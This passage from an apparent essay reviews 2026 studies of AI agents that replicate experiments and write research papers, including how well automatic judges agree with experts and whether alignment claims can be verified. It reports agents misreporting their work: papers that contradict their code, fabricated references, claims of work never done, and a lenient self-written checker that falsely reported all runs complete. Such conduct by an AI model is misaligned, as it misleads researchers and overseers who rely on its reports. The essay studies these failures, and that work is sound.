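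To score these attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric, or marking scheme, for each task without seeing the hidden figure. GPT-5.5 then applies the rubric with access to the agent's code, a log of its actions and the original figure. It gives a mark between 0 and 1 for each of five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
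- how well the agent used its hour
- whether it acted honestly

Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that gives instructions to a much larger coding agent, GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues trained it with a version of GRPO on 242 tasks from machine learning papers, using the average as the reward. They kept 68 tasks for testing, all from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

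Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third. Faraday's average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's. It beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. As a control, the researchers tested the same small model with the same coding agent but without the training, and it did worst of all. So the gain came from the training and not just from giving GPT-5.5 a supervisor.

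In one task, the agents had to train a network to produce a regular rhythm, and the first attempts failed. When Faraday's coding agent started to set the weights by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the right behaviour and then picked a saved version that showed it. Faraday and GPT-5.5 could both produce a convincing figure, but only Faraday tested whether a network can learn the rhythm.

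How much these scores mean depends on the judge. Falck and colleagues compared its rankings with those of people who had done or were doing a PhD, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share in the opposite order)

The judge and the human experts put about 60% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.19). Two experts agreed on 65% of pairs (τ = 0.30), and two runs of the judge agreed on 83% (τ = 0.66). The judge is much more consistent with itself than the experts are with each other, but it agrees with them only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The comparison may be too harsh, because the researchers picked tasks on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed most.

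The same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage. They say these comparisons can't show which agent people would prefer on average.

Replica also teaches an agent to carry out replications, not to predict which papers will fail. The reward treats the published figure as correct. An agent that did everything right and discovered that the claim was false could get no marks for matching the figure or supporting the claim, which would limit its reward to 0.6. This matters little for famous papers whose results probably hold. To teach a model to recognise unsound papers, researchers would need to include papers that fail and reward the model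 for predicting which ones do.

### Papers written by AI agents

A model that judges research will increasingly have to judge papers that other models wrote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers, each from a broad topic such as computer vision. One automatic reviewer read only the manuscripts. A panel made up of the three agents also saw the code and logs. Both scored the papers from 0 to 10, and people then compared the papers with the files:

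| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Paper contradicts its files | Fake or faulty references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as human submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference, which averaged 5.42. They also scored half a point higher than Codex's papers, although they contradicted their own files six times as often. Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared when reviewers also saw the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

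The lower scores may not come entirely from seeing the files, because the two sets of reviewers were different. The panel might have been harsher even with only the manuscripts. Asking the same panel to review each paper with and without the files would show how much the files affected the scores.

The manuscript-only reviewer was not much use on papers written by humans either. Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and classified each as an acceptance or a rejection. It accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

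A larger share of papers failed in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated what a good follow-up must contain. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed the integrity check. Of these, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded results, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

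Some of these defects look more like carelessness than deception. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program meant to run them. It then wrote a checker that used the same incomplete list, so the checker reported that all 41 runs had finished. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking of this kind in 58 of the 64 attempts they inspected.

A paper failed the integrity check if it broke even one rule, but this strictness explains little of the result, since 104 of the 135 papers would still fail if they had to pass only 90% of the rules. The judge is a bigger concern because it was GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote 15 of the papers and got the best result, with 11 passes. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies the same papers, the judge had to explain each verdict and cite evidence, so people can at least check for favouritism.

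The study doesn't show that AI-written papers are worse than human ones, because no people attempted the same tasks. Human papers often fail strict checks too. Most of the NeurIPS papers that AuditOwl checked failed, though its rules differed from the study's.

The study's text is inconsistent about how many agents it tested. It reports results for 135 papers from nine agents, but its introduction of the agents lists only seven, and parts of the analysis refer to 105 papers, which is seven times 15. It also calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent with any passes, although the results table shows three agents with passes. The researchers probably added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 late and did not update every passage. The totals in the table are consistent, so the figure of 114 still holds. Separating the two groups also shows how fast agents are improving. The original seven passed the integrity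 check on 6 of 105 papers, and the two apparent additions passed on 15 of 30.

Research can be honestly reported and still be poor. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering without help, but the original researchers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the agents were poor judges of what was worth publishing.

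### Why good signs stop working

Many signs of a trustworthy paper are informative only because they take work that careless authors skip. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 papers that replicated and 40 of 100 that didn't averaged their results over several seeds, a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose an AI agent writes the non-replicating papers and can fill in a table of averages without running the seeds. If 80 of those 100 papers include such a table, the ratio falls to 1 and the table no longer helps a reader judge whether a paper will replicate.

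The same can happen to clear prose, a long reference list, or a section on limitations. In *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026) want reviewers to spend more of their time on code and data, because polished writing no longer takes effort and expertise but checking the methods and analysis still does.

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors submit their code and a list of claims. The conference would then generate the text that reviewers read, along with a report on whether the results reproduce and whether the baselines are fair. Authors could correct misunderstandings by changing the code or the claims, but they could not edit the text.

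Reading a paper's code can expose errors that the manuscript alone would not reveal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist describes an AI reviewer that read the code behind a brain-imaging paper. The paper reported testing its model on 1,000 random splits of the data, but the code used 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region.

But an agent can also write code and logs, so their presence alone may become as uninformative as good prose. They are useful because someone can run the code and compare the output with the logs. The files also have to include the failed attempts, because if an agent tries 20 versions and deletes 19, its paper can still match the remaining code perfectly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) names four hidden faults to look for in automated research: badly chosen benchmarks, data leakage,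 misused metrics, and picking the best result afterwards.

A correct result can also hide bad reasoning. The 2026 paper *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known quantity in simulated particle physics. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed.

### Can replication teach a model to judge alignment claims?

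The case for training on replication is that it provides many tasks whose answers don't depend on how good a proposal sounds. To repeat an experiment from an incomplete description, an agent has to work out which details matter and what counts as a fair test. Falck and colleagues point out that many human researchers begin by replicating existing results. Faraday's gains also carried over to sciences it had not trained on, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to reproduce machine learning figures.

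Such an agent could test claims in many alignment papers. It could rerun an experiment on whether a model admits to lying, or compare a sparse autoencoder with a partly random one. If replication training taught models to request controls like the partly random autoencoder, it would help them judge much of the published work.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most important claims are different because nobody can directly measure whether an AI system is aligned. Researchers instead study proxies, such as tests of honesty or models deliberately trained to misbehave. Suppose a new model admits its lies in 95% of test cases, and ten teams repeat the test and get the same figure. They have replicated the measurement, but they still don't know whether the model will be honest when it is more capable and believes that nobody is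 testing it. Every replication could miss a mistake about that, and people may discover it only after they have deployed the model.

Human approval isn't enough to show that alignment research is right, because people may approve research that is wrong. Doing more studies may not help much if AI agents make the same mistake in all of them. Suppose nine studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 2%. If they share an assumption that makes them all right or all wrong together, the chance is still 20%.

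Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on easier tasks and relying on what they learn to carry over to harder ones. But if researchers can't check the answer to a task, they can't directly check whether the learning has carried over to it. The other option they consider is to split a hard question into parts that people can supervise more easily. An agent trained on replications could then check the experimental parts, but someone would still have to judge what the parts imply together.

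The two sides therefore disagree more about how far the skill will transfer than about whether replication is useful. The existing evidence doesn't settle this, because Faraday moved from one set of checkable tasks to another and *TASTE* shows only whether a model shares researchers' preferences. In the *TASTE* discussion, the team member expected models to get much better at judging research with clear measures of success, but was unsure how much of that improvement would carry over to safety questions that lack such measures. The team member added that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check benchmark easily improved judgement on others.

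Researchers could already test part of whether a model's judgment transfers from ordinary machine learning to alignment research. They could train a model to predict which ordinary machine learning results replicate, ask it which published alignment results will disappear once someone adds a missing control, and then run those controls. Accurate predictions would show that the model can judge alignment experiments, but not that it can judge whether a successful experiment makes a future system safe.
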